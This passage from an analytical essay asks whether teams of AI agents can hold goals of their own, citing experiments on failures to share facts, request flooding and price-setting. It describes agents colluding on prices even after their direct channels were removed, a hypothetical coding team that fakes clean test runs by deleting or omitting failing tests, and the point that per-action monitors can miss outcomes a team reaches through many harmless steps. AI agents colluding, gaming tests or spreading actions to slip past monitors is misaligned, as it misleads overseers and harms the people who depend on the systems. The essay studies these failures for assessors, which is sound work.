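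Newer models can also do worse together than alone. In another experiment, Anthropic divided the facts relevant to a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance, since there were two options. Someone who saw only the votes might conclude that the agents wanted the worse option, when in fact they had failed to share or emphasise what they knew.

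Comparisons between teams and single agents can also mislead in the other direction. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in a set of open-source projects, while agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. However, roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the directories where the independent agents had been told to look. Inside those directories, the team and the independent agents used about the same amount of computation per flaw.

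### Does the group restore the outcome?

All these results could be effects of interaction, and a critic can fairly say that calling them the group's goals adds nothing. When Anthropic had agents compete to run jobs on a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent was trying to run its own jobs, not to block the queue. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) connects such cases to a long tradition of research on how people who share a goal can each act sensibly and still produce bad results for the group. Four of the five classic failures it discusses have occurred in Anthropic's own multi-agent systems.

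The critic's reading and the group-goal reading predict different responses to an obstacle. An assessor can test them by replacing a member or blocking the usual route to the outcome, then checking whether the group restores the outcome. If an engineer limited each agent to one request a minute, the flood would stop. The agents might look for other ways to get their jobs done, but they would have no reason to look for other ways to block the queue.

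Now suppose the coding assistant, which keeps notes between jobs, reports a clean test run in 95% of them, usually because the coder has deleted a failing test. The engineer puts in a coder that never touches the tests, and the figure drops to 40%. If it stays there, the clean runs were the old coder's doing. If it climbs back to 90% because the planner has started leaving the awkward test out of its instructions, the team has restored the outcome by another route. (The retry loop passes this test for approved drafts but not for cheating.)

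The planner may have wanted clean runs all along, however, so the engineer should also try the planner with a different coder and no reviewer. If it still leaves out the test, the goal was the planner's own, and testing the planner would have revealed it. If it leaves out the test only after the reviewer has sent work back several times, no member pursues clean runs on its own, and the goal depends on how the team is organised. Attributing the goal to the team is also useful to the engineer, because "this team will get a clean run somehow" would keep predicting the result after members are replaced, while a list of the members' goals would need revising each time.

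The clearest case so far of agents reaching the same outcome after one route was blocked comes from a pricing game. Anthropic had between three and eight agents with the same wholesale costs sell to the same market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

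The sellers' own interests may explain what looks like a group protecting its high prices. Suppose the wholesale price is 10 and three sellers share 90 customers at a price of 16. Each earns 30 × 6 = 180 a round. A seller who cuts the price to 15 takes all the customers and earns 90 × 5 = 450 that round. If everyone then drops to 11, each earns 30 a round. Over three rounds, the price-cutter earns 510, but would have earned 540 if everyone had stayed at 16. A selfish seller who looks three rounds ahead will therefore keep the price up, much as List's strikers can each have their own reasons for staying out.

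It would be more informative to replace one seller with another that is instructed to sell as much as possible, whatever the profit. If the others matched its low prices from then on, the collusion would have depended on what each seller wanted. If they pressured the newcomer until it raised its price, and the market price then returned to 16, the group would be maintaining high prices even with a member that doesn't want them. The sellers' interests might also explain that result, but an observer could predict it without knowing what each seller wanted.

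A pattern can survive a change of members without being a goal of the group. In the naming game, Ashery and colleagues waited until a population had settled on one letter and then added copies that always used the other. The rest of the population switched only when the number of these dissenters passed a threshold, which was higher when the settled letter was the one that populations favoured. This resistance to change doesn't show that the population has a goal, since a ball at the bottom of a bowl also resists being moved. If the experimenter removed the winning letter from the list, the copies would probably agree on another one, since populations with many different lists have done so. They would be restoring agreement rather than the letter, and each copy's aim of matching its partner already explains that.

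The thousand agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem differ from these populations because their engineers gave them a common goal. Martin and colleagues listed 60 statements to prove and left the lead agent and its helpers to organise the rest. The shared database could in principle let one helper take over from another that had dropped out. The harness also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining and encouraged it each time to keep going. Removing helpers at random, then the lead, and then the reminders would show how much of the team's persistence came from its members and how much from the software around them.

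In the same experiment, a program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed each action afterwards. Checking commands one at a time can stop an agent from taking an action that is harmful in itself. It is less likely to catch an outcome that a team reaches through many harmless steps by different members, particularly if the team can find other steps when one fails.
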